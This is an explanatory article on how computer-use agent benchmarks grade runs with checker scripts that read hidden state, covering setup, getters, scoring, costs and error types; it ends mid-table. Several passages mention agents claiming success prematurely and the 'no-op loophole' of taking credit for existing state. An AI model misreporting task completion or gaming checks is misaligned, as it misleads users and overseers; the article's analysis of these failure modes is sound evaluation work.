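# Checker scripts that read hidden application state in agent benchmarks, and why they fail on real websites and desktops

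## What a checker script is and what it can see that the agent cannot

An interface agent, also called a computer-use agent or graphical user interface (GUI) agent, is an AI system that operates a computer through the same screen a person would use. It receives a screenshot or the text of a web page and responds with a click, a keystroke or a swipe. A user gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "send a text message to Jane confirming I'll be there", and the agent works through the steps until it signals that it has finished.

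Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a procedure for deciding whether a run succeeded. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 on a desktop computer, and *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 on an emulated phone. All three mostly use checker scripts, which are programs written for particular tasks that inspect the result of the agent's run and return a score. A checker script can read privileged state, meaning database rows, files, settings and server records that an ordinary user can't access directly through the interface. It usually reads the final state, which is the condition of the machine or site when the agent stops.

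When these benchmarks came out, the best agents completed 14.41% of the tasks in WebArena, 12.24% in OSWorld and 30.6% in AndroidWorld, while people completed between 72% and 80%. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, reports a score of 83.4% on OSWorld for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. A script's occasional wrong verdicts matter more at this level, because the same number of them could account for a fair share of the failures when only one run in six fails, rather than seven in eight.

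### Who decides that a run succeeded

A researcher who trains an agent on a game can read the agent's score from the game. Rawles and colleagues point out that real apps and websites provide no such signal. A messaging app, for example, has no indicator of whether the agent sent the message the user wanted.

Asking the agent whether it succeeded is easy but unreliable. According to *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for supervising interface agents, these agents often report success too early because they mistake sending the "finished" signal for having changed anything. The design therefore forbids an agent from certifying its own work. People can judge runs, but not as many as benchmarks and training require. A model judge, which is a language or vision-language model that decides from evidence whether a run succeeded, scales better, but Rawles and colleagues considered such judges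 not fully reliable in 2024. Model judges have since gained some acceptance, and model-based evaluation makes up 11.53% of the score in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld.

### State and observation

The case for scripts rests on a distinction that WebArena and OSWorld both take from the theory of sequential decisions. Xie and colleagues describe a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts on a world it sees only in part. The model has five pieces:

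- S, the set of states. A state is the complete condition of the machine at one moment, down to every file and setting.
- O, the set of observations. An observation is what reaches the agent, such as a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a structured text listing of the elements on the screen).
- A, the set of actions, here mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes.
- T: S × A → S, the transition function, which gives the next state from the current state and the action.
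- R: S × A → [0, 1], the reward function.

At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and issues an action aₜ. The machine then moves from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ and returns a new observation. The loop ends when the agent issues DONE or FAIL, or when it runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments). The reward, given at the last step, is 1 if the changes of state meet the goal, possibly a fraction if they partly meet it, and 0 otherwise. An agent that correctly gives up on an infeasible task also earns credit. Zhou and colleagues use almost the same setup, except that their reward function takes the whole sequence of actions and states as input.

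Neither reward function uses observations, but the agent does. In *ENVS* (2026), a method for training desktop agents, the agent chooses each action based on the instruction and the history of observations and actions, because screenshots show only part of the desktop. The script therefore grades using the state s, which the agent can see only partly, through its observations o.

Suppose the agent has typed "I'll be there" into a conversation with Jane and tapped Send. The screenshot shows Jane's name and a bubble with the text in it, while the phone's message database holds a record of the message. *Telephony.TextBasedSmsColumns*, the official Android Developers documentation for that record, lists fields including the other party's address, the body of the message, the date of sending and an error code. Another field, "type", is 2 for a sent message, 3 for a draft, 4 for a message in the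 outbox, 5 for a failed message and 6 for a queued one. A screenshot taken a second after the tap may look the same whether the message has been sent or is still queued, but the type field will differ. The record also holds an address where the screen may show only a name, so it identifies the recipient even if the contact list has two Janes.

AndroidWorld contains a task of this kind, with a random phone number and a random text in place of Jane and her confirmation. The script empties the message database before the run and afterwards searches it for a message with the right number and text. Emptying the database prevents what *Task-State Governance* calls the no-op loophole, in which an agent claims credit for something that was already there. Besides having access to the database, the script has no instruction to interpret, because the benchmark sets the number, the text and the starting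 state. The agent has to find the app, enter the number, type the text correctly and notice whether the message was sent, while the script only has to look up the message.

Even so, the record describes the sender's phone, not whether Jane's phone received the message. The closest evidence in the database is a status field, which holds −1 when no status has come back.

Some tasks, such as answering "When did Jane last write to me?", don't change anything in the application. The script compares the agent's answer with a gold reference, the correct value stored with the task. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes WebArena's checks as a mixture, with some comparing the answer, some the address of the final page, and some the content of the application. When the task is purely a question, the script's only advantage over the agent is that somebody worked out the answer beforehand.

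Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, write the script and the model judge as formulas. A script computes r = F_T(S_env), where S_env is the state of the environment after the run. A typical model judge computes r = G(T, S_traj) from the instruction T and screenshots of the run, which are weaker evidence than the state itself. T is a subscript in the first formula because developers have to write a new function F for every task, which takes more labour than using a single model G that accepts any instruction.

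### Outcomes in place of demonstrations

Many datasets earlier than checker scripts consisted of recorded human demonstrations, and a grader compared each of the agent's actions with the human's action at that step. This method doesn't need a working phone or website, and it can cover many tasks and apps. Rawles and colleagues list 15,283 tasks over 833 apps for AndroidControl, a demonstration dataset, compared with 116 tasks over 20 apps for their own benchmark.

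Comparing an agent's steps with a human recording can mark correct work as wrong, because the same goal can be reached in many ways. An agent can text Jane by opening the messaging app and typing her number, finding her among the contacts, or replying in an old conversation. If the human in the recording typed the number, a step-by-step comparison marks an agent that starts from the contacts as wrong from its first tap, although both send the same message to the same number. Xie and colleagues object that such grading assumes a single solution and penalizes correct alternatives. Rawles and colleagues add that real environments do not always respond the same way twice, and that an agent may make a mistake, notice it and recover, finishing the task despite a messy record of steps. Zhou and colleagues argue for judging functional correctness, which means whether the result achieves the goal,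 regardless of the sequence of clicks.

A script that checks only the end state can miss mistakes made along the way. If an agent sends the confirmation to Jane's brother by mistake and then to Jane, a script that looks only for the required record gives it full marks. Dong also objects that a verdict on the end state doesn't show a developer whether the agent mistyped or missed a button. OSWorld-Pro therefore divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals for model judges to grade, and Claude Opus 5 reaches 75.7% on that measure. Some tasks leave no lasting trace of success. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that inspects the machine after the run with read-only tools and abstains when success depends on something transient during the run.

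### Degrees of privilege

Checker scripts vary widely in how much privileged access they have. At the low end, a script reads a page that any logged-in user could read. To check a forum post, WebArena's script opens the post's address and runs a line of JavaScript that extracts the text. To check a timer, AndroidWorld's script reads the display from the interface tree, a kind of listing that the agent also receives. The agent could have looked up everything these scripts read, but each script is also given the place to look and the result to expect.

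A script with somewhat more privilege can call an API (a channel that a website provides for other programs) or open saved files. Files matter a good deal on a desktop. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user wants to export a LibreOffice presentation to the desktop as an image called res.png. The application's window isn't enough to confirm that the file exists and has the right content, so checking the result requires opening the file.

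OSWorld's scripts also read data inside applications through methods that aren't part of ordinary use. Xie and colleagues opened remote debugging ports in the browser Chrome and the media player VLC, read Chrome's cookies, and used reverse-engineering tools to decrypt account information in the mail program Thunderbird.

The most privileged scripts control the whole machine or server. OSWorld runs inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which the host can restore to a saved snapshot. AndroidWorld uses the Android Debug Bridge, a developer's channel into the phone that gives complete access to its files, app databases and settings. WebArena's scripts can query a site's database because the researchers run the site. Scripts with this much access can change state as well as read it. For example, AndroidWorld empties the message database, and it sets the phone's clock to the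 same minute of 15 October 2023 before every task. A script that can only read has to work with whatever an earlier user left behind.

*VeriCUA* (2026), a system in which a model judge chooses its own evidence, sorts that evidence into three kinds by source. The trajectory is the record of the run, with its screenshots, actions and reasoning. The surface is the current interface, which the judge can inspect afresh. Persisted state is what the machine has stored. For the message to Jane, these would be the recorded tap on Send, the conversation as it currently appears, and the row in the database. A judge may have the trajectory without the other two.

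Shi and colleagues assembled 321 recorded desktop runs and sorted the tasks by the evidence a judge would need. In 192 of them the judge had to inspect a generated file, and in 89 it needed hidden state such as preferences or configuration files. The other 40, about one in eight, were of a kind that a judge can typically assess from the visible interface. The collection was built to test judges on evidence outside the visible interface, and it drew partly on OSWorld's tasks, so these proportions are a poor guide to what people ask of agents day to day. "Hidden" also means absent from the screenshot, so a judge that can click might be able to check a preference by opening the preferences window.

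### Wrong verdicts in scores and in training

A script can make two kinds of error. A false failure, which the papers call a false negative, is correct work scored as failed. A false pass, or false positive, is wrong, incomplete or faked work scored as successful. Both can happen with the instruction about Jane. If the agent writes "Yes, see you there" and the script accepts only the exact words "I'll be there", the result is a false failure. AndroidWorld avoids this by specifying the message text. If the agent sends the right words to Jane and also to everyone else in the contact list, a script that checks only for Jane's record returns a false pass.

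A broken task is one that no agent could complete as released because its instruction, environment or reference is faulty. For example, a task that names Jane would be broken if the phone had no contact called Jane and the instruction gave no number. Benchmarks also contain tasks that are impossible on purpose, which are not broken. One WebArena task asks for the contact number of a shop that does not give one, and the agent passes by reporting that the number is not available.

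*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) turns these distinctions into labels for runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Reviewers label a failure genuine if the run does not satisfy the task and a human grader would also reject it. Otherwise, they attribute the failure to the script or a broken task, or mark it unclear. Because the sample contains only runs scored as failures, the audit cannot estimate how often scripts pass runs that should fail.

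Reviewers and checker scripts can both misjudge whether an agent succeeded. The reviewers in that audit worked from screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, which is less than OSWorld's scripts can read, so they may miss that a file never saved. Shi and colleagues instead treat the script's output as the truth when grading other judges, but a script cannot detect that its own reference answer is wrong.

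The same verdict often serves as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt tasks and adjusts it towards whatever earned reward. Rawles and colleagues present AndroidWorld's checks as reward signals from the outset. *ENVS* applies OSWorld's script to the attempts that a search procedure generates, keeps the ones that pass and trains on them. Errors do more harm here than on a leaderboard, because a false pass trains the model to repeat whatever passed the script and a false failure withholds reward from an approach that works. Suh and colleagues use the benchmark's script only to measure the finished program. During learning, their method revises its programs using feedback from model judges. In their formal set-up, they give two examples of a held-out success indicator, the script and a user's unknown preferences.

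## How checkers read and compare the final state in WebArena, OSWorld and AndroidWorld

Before the agent starts, a setup program puts the website, desktop or phone into a known condition. The agent then works until it stops or runs out of steps. Some benchmarks next prepare the machine for reading, for example by saving a file still open in an editor. The checker script runs last. Its getter (WebArena calls it a locator) fetches the relevant piece of state, its comparator tests that state against what the task requires, and a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number.

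The difficulty of the check depends on how a benchmark divides the work among these stages. If the setup program created the calendar events that the agent should delete, the comparator needs only a list of them. The getter has to fetch the answer when a task asks for a live figure from the internet, because nobody can prepare that answer in advance.

### The known start

A script that reads only the final state can't distinguish between a calendar from which the agent deleted a meeting and one that never had the meeting. Resetting the calendar before the task to a chosen state that includes the meeting ensures that an agent can't pass by doing nothing.

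WebArena's sites run in Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs. Each site has its own package, called an image, which holds its code and database. To reset a site, the researcher deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Zhou and colleagues note that many tasks only look something up without changing the data, so they need no reset. In the starting state, a stored cookie logs the agent in on every site, and the shopping account has a history of more than 35 orders over two years. That history has to be fixed for a question like "When was the last time I bought shampoo" to have a fixed answer.

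A complete snapshot of a desktop for every task would take up gigabytes per task. OSWorld therefore restores a shared snapshot of the virtual machine, then runs setup steps for each task, such as downloading files, opening a document or resizing a window. One task begins with a presentation open at its fifth page. OSWorld has 302 different starting states for its 369 tasks, and many imitate work in progress, since people often want help when several programs are already open.

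AndroidWorld fixes the phone model, the Android version, the version of each app and the clock. It also writes data into the apps before each task. This includes the data the agent has to work on and what Rawles and colleagues call noise, which is expenses, events or files that resemble the target but that the agent should leave alone.

### WebArena: answers, addresses and page text

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, with about three versions of each. For tasks that ask a question, two annotators worked out each reference answer independently, and a third decided if they disagreed. A function r_info(â, a\*) then compares the agent's answer â with the reference a\* in one of three ways:

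- **exact_match** gives 1 only if the two are identical. It suits questions with a standard form of answer, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations, "Samantha Jones".
- **must_include** gives 1 if the agent's answer contains the reference. For a task that asks for the name and email address behind a phone number, the script applies it twice, once for "Sean Miller" and once for his address, and ignores the wording around them.
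- **fuzzy_match** asks a language model, GPT-4 in the original version, whether the two mean the same. It handles answers such as a comparison of walking and driving times, where "2h58min", "2:58" and "2 hour 58 minutes" are all correct but have to go with walking and not with driving.

The fuzzy_match function prompts a model to help a teacher grade a student's answer, and supplies the question and the reference answer. The model can reply "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" earns a point. WebArena's scripts thus included a small model judge from the start, though its job is much narrower than judging a whole run because the prompt contains the right answer.

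Zhou and colleagues use GPT-4 in this way for 82 tasks, about a tenth of the benchmark. In 49 of them the answer is a date or a length of time, so the model only has to recognize different formats. They generated 900 test cases for dates and 900 for durations, and GPT-4 judged all of them correctly. They also checked 40 examples by hand and agreed with the model on 39. The generated tests are good evidence for dates and durations, but the evidence for the other 33 tasks, whose answers vary more, is the small hand check.

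A second function, r_prog(s), checks tasks that change a site or should end on a particular page. Its input s is the sequence of states during the run, so it can check earlier states as well as the last one. A locator fetches the relevant content, and the script applies exact_match or must_include to it. In the simplest case, the script reads only a URL. For "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" on GitLab, a code-sharing site, the URL of the page where the agent stopped must exactly match the URL of the merge-request list filtered by the user's name.

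A task on the forum site shows the fuller procedure. The user wants the agent to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". Once the agent has stopped, the script does the following:

1. It finds the address of the latest post from the last state of the run.
2. It opens that address and runs a line of JavaScript, `document.querySelector('.submission__inner').outerText`, which picks out the part of the page that holds the post and returns its text.
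3. It tests whether the address contains "/f/nyc", which shows that the post is in the New York forum.
4. It tests whether the text contains "a car in NYC".

The run succeeds if both tests pass. "Do I need a car in NYC?" would pass, and so would a long post about moving to the city with the same phrase in the middle. The script doesn't need to test whether the post is a sensible way of asking, because the annotator made that judgment when choosing a phrase that an acceptable post should contain.

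This check loads a fresh copy of the page, without querying the site's database. The script can therefore read what the server has saved, which the agent's last screenshot might not show. A draft that was typed into the form but never submitted would not appear in the fresh copy.

Zhou and colleagues say that a locator may be a database query, a call to the site's API or a JavaScript selection, whichever is feasible, but they don't say how many tasks use each. Of the five worked examples they print, three compare answers, one reads an address, the forum task reads an address and a page, and none queries a database. In a later table of reward methods, Rawles and colleagues list WebArena as "url/text-match" and OSWorld under device and cloud state. The share of WebArena tasks graded from the database is therefore unknown and may be small, although the benchmark is commonly described as grading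 that way. This matters for other people's websites, where a logged-in browser is enough to check an address or a page but not to query a database.

### OSWorld: getters and evaluator functions

Desktop tasks leave their results in different places. A finished spreadsheet is a file, a changed preference may be a line in a settings file, and a half-written email may exist only in an open window. OSWorld therefore gives each task a configuration file that lists, in order, the snapshot to restore, the setup steps, any post-processing, the data to fetch, and the evaluator function that tests that data, with its parameters.

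One of Xie and colleagues' example tasks requires the agent to delete Amazon's cookies, which are small records that the website has stored in the user's browser. The getter copies Chrome's cookie data from the virtual machine that the agent controls to the host computer, where the evaluator function checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone.

A second task asks for a table. The getters fetch the agent's file from the virtual machine and a gold reference file from cloud storage, and the function compares them. A third task asks the agent to bring up a certain screen, and the script fetches the accessibility tree to check whether that screen is there. A rule is enough to define success in the cookie task, but the table task requires somebody to make the correct table first.

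The access that a getter needs depends on the program:

| Program | What the script reads | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice | Saved spreadsheets, documents and presentations | Software libraries for Office files; for properties that these don't cover, the XML inside the file |
| Chrome | Open pages, their HTML, cookies | A browser-automation library on the host, connected to Chrome through a forwarded port |
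| Thunderbird | Settings, account data, unsent drafts | The user's profile folder, a decryption tool, the accessibility tree |
| VLC | The running player, its settings, output files | The player's own web interface, its configuration file, the accessibility tree |
| VS Code | Edited files, internal settings | An extension that the researchers wrote and installed, and the settings file |
| GIMP | Edited images, preferences | Image-processing libraries and configuration files |

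Much of this access exists only because the researchers prepared the machine. VS Code, a code editor, did not expose everything they wanted to test, so they wrote an extension that the script calls at each evaluation. When a task asks the agent to write an email but not send it, however, the script reads the open compose window through the accessibility tree, which an agent could also read.

OSWorld can carry out post-processing before the getters run, such as bringing a window to the front, saving a file or reopening an application. An editor keeps recent changes in memory, so a script that read the file on disk without saving first would find the old version. However, post-processing means the script grades a slightly different state from the one the agent left. If an agent made every edit correctly but never pressed Save, a forced save turns its work into a finished file. This is reasonable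 if the user wanted the edits and would have saved the file anyway, but generous if the user asked for a file to send to somebody.

For some questions the right answer changes over time, such as the number of citations a researcher's paper has received. Xie and colleagues put a small web crawler inside the getter to look up the value during evaluation, and the function compares it with the agent's result. The script loses much of its advantage in these cases because it has to find the same number as the agent. The researchers can still specify which page it reads, but it depends on a website they don't control.

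OSWorld has 134 evaluator functions for 369 tasks. Xie and colleagues count five for WebArena and take the difference as a sign of how varied OSWorld's tasks are. Their table also lists 125 for MiniWoB++, an older benchmark of 125 tasks on small artificial web pages, so a large number of functions doesn't by itself make a benchmark realistic. OSWorld's count does show how little desktop checks have in common. WebArena can reuse must_include for a name, an address or a forum post, but a function that compares two spreadsheets can't check a cookie.

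Thirty OSWorld tasks, or 8.1%, are deliberately impossible, usually because a user asked for a feature that the program no longer has or never had. Ten of them involve the image editor GIMP. The script fetches no state for these tasks and gives the agent the point for declaring FAIL, so an agent that declared FAIL on every task in the benchmark would score 8.1%.

The first OSWorld results included fractional scores, although *OSWorld 2.0* describes the original benchmark's scoring as pass or fail. The model Mixtral scored 0.09% on the 101 tasks that involve several applications, or about a tenth of one task.

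### AndroidWorld: rows, files and settings

Android apps store their data in more uniform ways than desktop programs. Many use SQLite, a common format for small databases, and others write files. AndroidWorld reads both through the Android Debug Bridge. The same function can test whether a file exists for a note-taking app, a file manager and a media player. To produce rewards, AndroidEnv, which AndroidWorld builds on, required researchers to change an app's source code so that the app itself logged successes, which rules out any app whose code is unavailable.

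The task list that Rawles and colleagues published names a method of validation for each of the 116 tasks. The totals are:

| Method in the task list | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | 50 | Add an expense |
| File system | 24 | Create a note with a given text |
| File system and database | 1 | Create a note and text its content to a number |
| System API | 14 | Turn Bluetooth off |
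| String match | 20 | Say how many runs the user went on this week |
| Elements on the screen | 7 | Start the stopwatch |

These labels don't always match the code printed elsewhere in the paper. The list puts creating a VLC playlist under string match, but the printed code runs a database query. A task to turn on Wi-Fi and open an app is also listed under string match, but its code tests the setting and the app directly. Conversely, nine of the 50 database tasks are questions about the user's calendar, and the printed definition of one ends by matching the agent's answer against a string. Sorted by what the script finally compares, about 84 tasks test stored state, 25 test an answer and 7 test the screen.

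The seven screen checks are used where system state is impractical to inspect. Three concern the clock app and three take place on a web page. In the seventh, the agent has to fill in the form for a new contact without saving it, so a correct run leaves no new contact in the database and the only sign of success is the text in the form.

WebArena and OSWorld store a fixed set of tasks. AndroidWorld generates each task from a template and random values, so the same task may involve a different event, file name or phone number each time. Each task's program has separate parts that draw the values, set up the phone, test for success and clean up afterwards. The success test receives the same values as the setup and can compute the expected result from them, so a stored gold reference is mostly unnecessary.

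Whoever writes the script must therefore make the test hold for every combination of values. The score also depends on which values are drawn. Rawles and colleagues ran the same agent with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the values, and it completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks. Part of the variation came from the interface. In the expense app, some categories are visible at once and others appear only after a sideways scroll, which the agent never discovered. The database test is the same in both cases, because the database stores every category the same way.

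**A deletion, row by row.** One template for the calendar app reads "delete all events scheduled for this {day_of_week}". Suppose the program draws Wednesday. Since the phone's clock starts on Sunday 15 October, the agent should delete the events of 18 October. The setup writes some events for that day into the app's database and adds noise events on other days. With invented titles, the rows might look like this:

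| Event | Date | Before the run | After a correct run | After an agent clears the whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | Wed 18 Oct | present | gone | gone |
| Budget call | Wed 18 Oct | present | gone | gone |
| Team lunch | Thu 19 Oct | present | present | gone |
| Piano lesson | Fri 20 Oct | present | present | gone |

The agent has to work out which date "this Wednesday" means, go to it in the calendar, find both events and delete them one by one or together. The script only has to query the database for those events, which it already has listed because the setup created them. In Rawles and colleagues' simplified code, the run succeeds if the query finds none of them (`!sql_rows_exist(expected_events)`).

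That line alone would also accept the last column of the table, where the agent has deleted everything. The noise events let the script catch this mistake, but only if it also checks that they are still there. A full check on a deletion therefore confirms that the right rows are gone and that the rest remain. To check that an expense was added, the script looks for a row with the right name, amount and category that was not there before.

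For tasks that only ask for information, Rawles and colleagues replaced the individual programs with a structured description. It states which data to create, which data to exclude and how to derive the answer, which can mean counting the matching items, adding them up or returning a field unchanged. For the question "What events do I have {date}?", the setup creates an event with a known title on that date. A rule keeps events added as noise off the same date, since a second event would change the right answer.

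The instruction also tells the agent to reply with titles only, separated by commas if there are several. Because AndroidWorld restricts the wording this way, a plain string comparison can be enough to check the answer, whereas WebArena accepts free wording and needs a language model to compare answers. The restriction also makes the request less like something a person would say to an assistant.

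**Composite scores.** Because each test depends only on the state, a benchmark author can combine two of them without writing a new one. One task asks the agent to create a note in the app Markor and send its content by text message. Its score is

(file_exists(file_name, content=text) + message_exists(phone_number, message)) / 2

so an agent that writes the note and never sends it earns 0.5. The task of turning on Wi-Fi and opening an app has the same form. Equal weights are a choice of convenience. A user who wanted the message sent may find half the credit too much for a note that nobody else has read, while a user who wanted a record may find it about right. Rawles and colleagues value partial credit for another reason: it gives researchers a signal of progress on tasks that agents can't yet finish.

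### Weighted checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. In OSWorld 2.0, which appeared in June 2026 with 108 tasks, the median is about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the reimbursement rules, collect receipts from an email account, match them with bank charges, find the employee's details in an old report, and fill in and submit the form. A single pass-or-fail test would give zero both to an agent that did nothing and to one that made a mistake on the last page, so *OSWorld 2.0* divides the result into checkpoints, 27.25 per task on average.

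The script tests all the checkpoints on the final state. It doesn't require the agent to reach them in a particular order, so the objection to grading against a recorded demonstration doesn't apply. Each checkpoint is worth a set share of the task's score. If the checkpoint for the claimed amount were worth a tenth of the score, a claim that was correct except for the amount would score 0.9.

Fetching the state is easier than this variety of tasks suggests because the researchers built the websites for the benchmark. It has 31 self-hosted sites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Most imitate commercial sites under other names, such as MailHub for Gmail, partly to keep agents from going to the real sites. Sites built on the common framework store their state in JSON, a structured text format, and expose it at the same kind of address. The setup writes the starting JSON, the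 agent works in the browser, and the evaluator reads the final JSON together with any files the agent uploaded. An identifier in the browser's cookie separates the data of parallel runs. Because the state has one format, a getter for the bank can work like a getter for the email service, which was not true of OSWorld's desktop programs.

The starting state alone does not always determine the correct final state. In some tasks the environment changes while the agent is working. For example, a manager may post a new budget limit in the team chat, and the correct final state then depends on that message. In other tasks the agent has to ask a question, and a language model playing the user answers from a fixed set of facts. The benchmark's designers control both the changes and the facts, so they still know what the final state should be.

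Some checkpoints can't be checked with a query, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements. For these, a model judge answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist. Its answers determine at most half of any task's score. To choose a judge, the researchers prepared three states from each of 20 tasks and compared four candidates' answers with those of human annotators. The candidates agreed with the humans on 93.0% to 98.5% of the checkpoints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. They were generally more reliable on text than on images.

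On a subset of tasks, the benchmark also runs eight checks for side effects such as a password in published code, a damaged document or a change to administrator rights. The results go into a separate safety report and may leave the completion score unchanged.

**Two ways to add up.** *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software to improve themselves, gives the formulas for the benchmark's two overall scores. If sᵢ is the score on task i, between 0 and 1, and N is the number of tasks, then

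Partial = 100 · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 · (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

In the table below, partial is the average credit, and binary is the percentage of tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average credit on tasks the agent did not complete. The two Qwen-CUA rows come from *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026), a report on a family of models trained for computer use, and the rest come from *OSWorld 2.0*. The first three models could take several actions per step.

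| Model | Binary (%) | Partial (%) | Average credit on unfinished tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | 36 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 19 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6 | 22.1 | 18 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 21.5 | 19 |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2 | 53.3 | 41 |
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5 | 48.4 | 37 |

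The models rank differently depending on which score is used. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but clearly behind it on completed tasks. Qwen-CUA-Max completes slightly more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 but earns slightly less credit overall. Someone who plans to finish the work by hand may care about the partial score. The binary score is more relevant for an expense claim that goes straight to the accounts department.

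With so many checkpoints, the partial score should be much higher than the completion rate, because a single miss is enough to fail a task. Suppose a task had 27 checkpoints of equal weight and an agent met each one independently with the same probability p. It would complete the task with probability p²⁷. To complete 20.6% of such tasks, it would need a p of about 0.94, and its partial score would then be 94%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed that many with a partial score of 54.8%, so it must meet all the checkpoints in some tasks and miss many in others. Task length is part of the explanation. None of the models that *OSWorld 2.0* plots completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, though their partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

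The binary score is also more sensitive to mistakes in the script. A faulty checkpoint worth 3% of a task lowers that task's partial score by at most three percentage points, but it can cause a completed task to be marked as failed. Mistakes by the model judge can have the same effect, and different experiments use different judges. The original experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both judge and simulated user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a system for running agents on long tasks, used Qwen 3.7-Plus for both roles and for the agent. It also let the agent run shell commands, which most of the official baselines did not have as a separate tool.

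Two scores may also come from different sets of tasks. The benchmark's maintainers correct faults by issuing a new numbered release and advise comparing results only within one release. Their own figures and those of *LongHorizon-Harness* come from the release of 24 June 2026. *RSIAgent* used only the 82 tasks in the 8 August release that can run offline. The setup failed in one of these tasks, so the script had no valid state to grade, and *RSIAgent* counted the task as zero in both scores.

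## What a checker costs to write, run and maintain

A checker script can read a database row in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to write it first and repair it when an application changes or an agent finds a correct solution that nobody expected. The published figures for OSWorld are detailed enough to estimate the effort that writing, running and repairing each take.

### Writing

Xie and colleagues report that a graduate student took about two hours on average to develop and examine the evaluation for one OSWorld task, and about another hour to construct the starting state. A person completes the median task in 112 seconds, so writing and examining the checker took roughly 64 times as long as doing the task.

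Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the benchmark over three months, or 4.9 hours per task. They spent 650 hours on the 268 tasks that use one application (about 2.4 hours each), 750 hours on the 101 tasks that use several (about 7.4 hours each), and the other 400 hours on double-checking.

The annotator chose a getter and an evaluator function for each task, wrote new ones when the library had none that fit, and tried them on invented test cases. Two other authors then attempted the task as an agent would, looking for unclear instructions, crashes and wrong verdicts. At this stage, checking takes at least as much work as doing the task, because people have to do the task to test the checker.

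Whether the hours are well spent depends on how often the script is used. If W is the time it takes to write and g is the time a person needs to grade one run by hand, the script has paid for itself after N runs, where

N = W / g

With W at two hours and g at two minutes, N is 60. The two minutes are an assumption, close to the time it takes to do the median task. Checking a single setting might take a grader only 30 seconds, which would raise N to 240, while going through a spreadsheet for ten minutes would lower it to 12. I left out the hour for the starting state because the agent needs that state whether a person or a script does the grading.

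Sixty runs per task is not many for a benchmark, but a user who wants a task done once will never reach that number. Xie and colleagues' first results covered 26 combinations of model and input format, so each script got almost half of its sixty runs from that paper alone.

### Running

Reusing a finished script takes almost no labour. Reading the state is a small part of the work even in *VeriCUA*, which writes new checks for every run. One pass on AndroidWorld takes about 100 seconds. Writing the checks takes about half of that and evaluating their conditions about a third, while running the getters and inspecting the context take under ten seconds together. A script written in advance skips the writing and can usually evaluate its conditions with a plain comparison. It also needs no model, with exceptions such as WebArena's fuzzy_match. VeriCUA uses 150,000 to 208,000 tokens (the word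 fragments that a model reads and writes) to judge one recorded WebArena run.

Scripts can also grade many runs at once. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a post by XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, reports that moving the benchmark to Amazon's cloud allowed up to 50 environments to run simultaneously and cut evaluation time from more than ten hours to minutes. Most of the remaining cost is for the agent and the machines it works on.

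Reinforcement learning needs cheap verdicts more than leaderboards do. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, train agents by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with one another. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the weight

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive weight more likely and those in attempts with a negative weight less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing to learn from the group. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, therefore run the model on every task before training starts and drop those that it almost always passes or almost always fails, so the scripts are busy even before the first update.

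Wang and colleagues trained on 10,858 tasks. If each task were attempted eight times, a single pass would produce about 87,000 runs, and a person grading them at two minutes each would need about 2,900 hours. Model judges could handle that volume, but Wang and colleagues argue that noise in the judges' verdicts destabilizes training. A script that reads only stored state always gives the same verdict, right or wrong, for the same state.

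### Maintaining

Xie and colleagues spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld in April 2024, and hundreds more maintaining it afterwards. Other laboratories still reported roughly 300 problems, including websites that had changed and scripts that rejected correct work. About ten people then spent about two months working through them for OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version released in July 2025. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

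If all ten had worked full time, the repair would have taken about 3,200 hours, well above the 1,800 spent building the benchmark. If they had worked half time, the repair would have taken roughly as long as the building. The team spent some of that time moving to the cloud and rewording instructions, but it fixed faulty tasks mainly by changing the evaluators, to keep scores as consistent with earlier ones as it could.

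The table adds these hours to the break-even calculation. Its last two rows favor human graders, because they count work that any benchmark would need, such as finding tasks, as part of the script's cost.

| Labour counted | Hours per task | Break-even at 2 minutes per grading | Break-even at 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation script and its examination | 2 | 60 runs | 240 runs |
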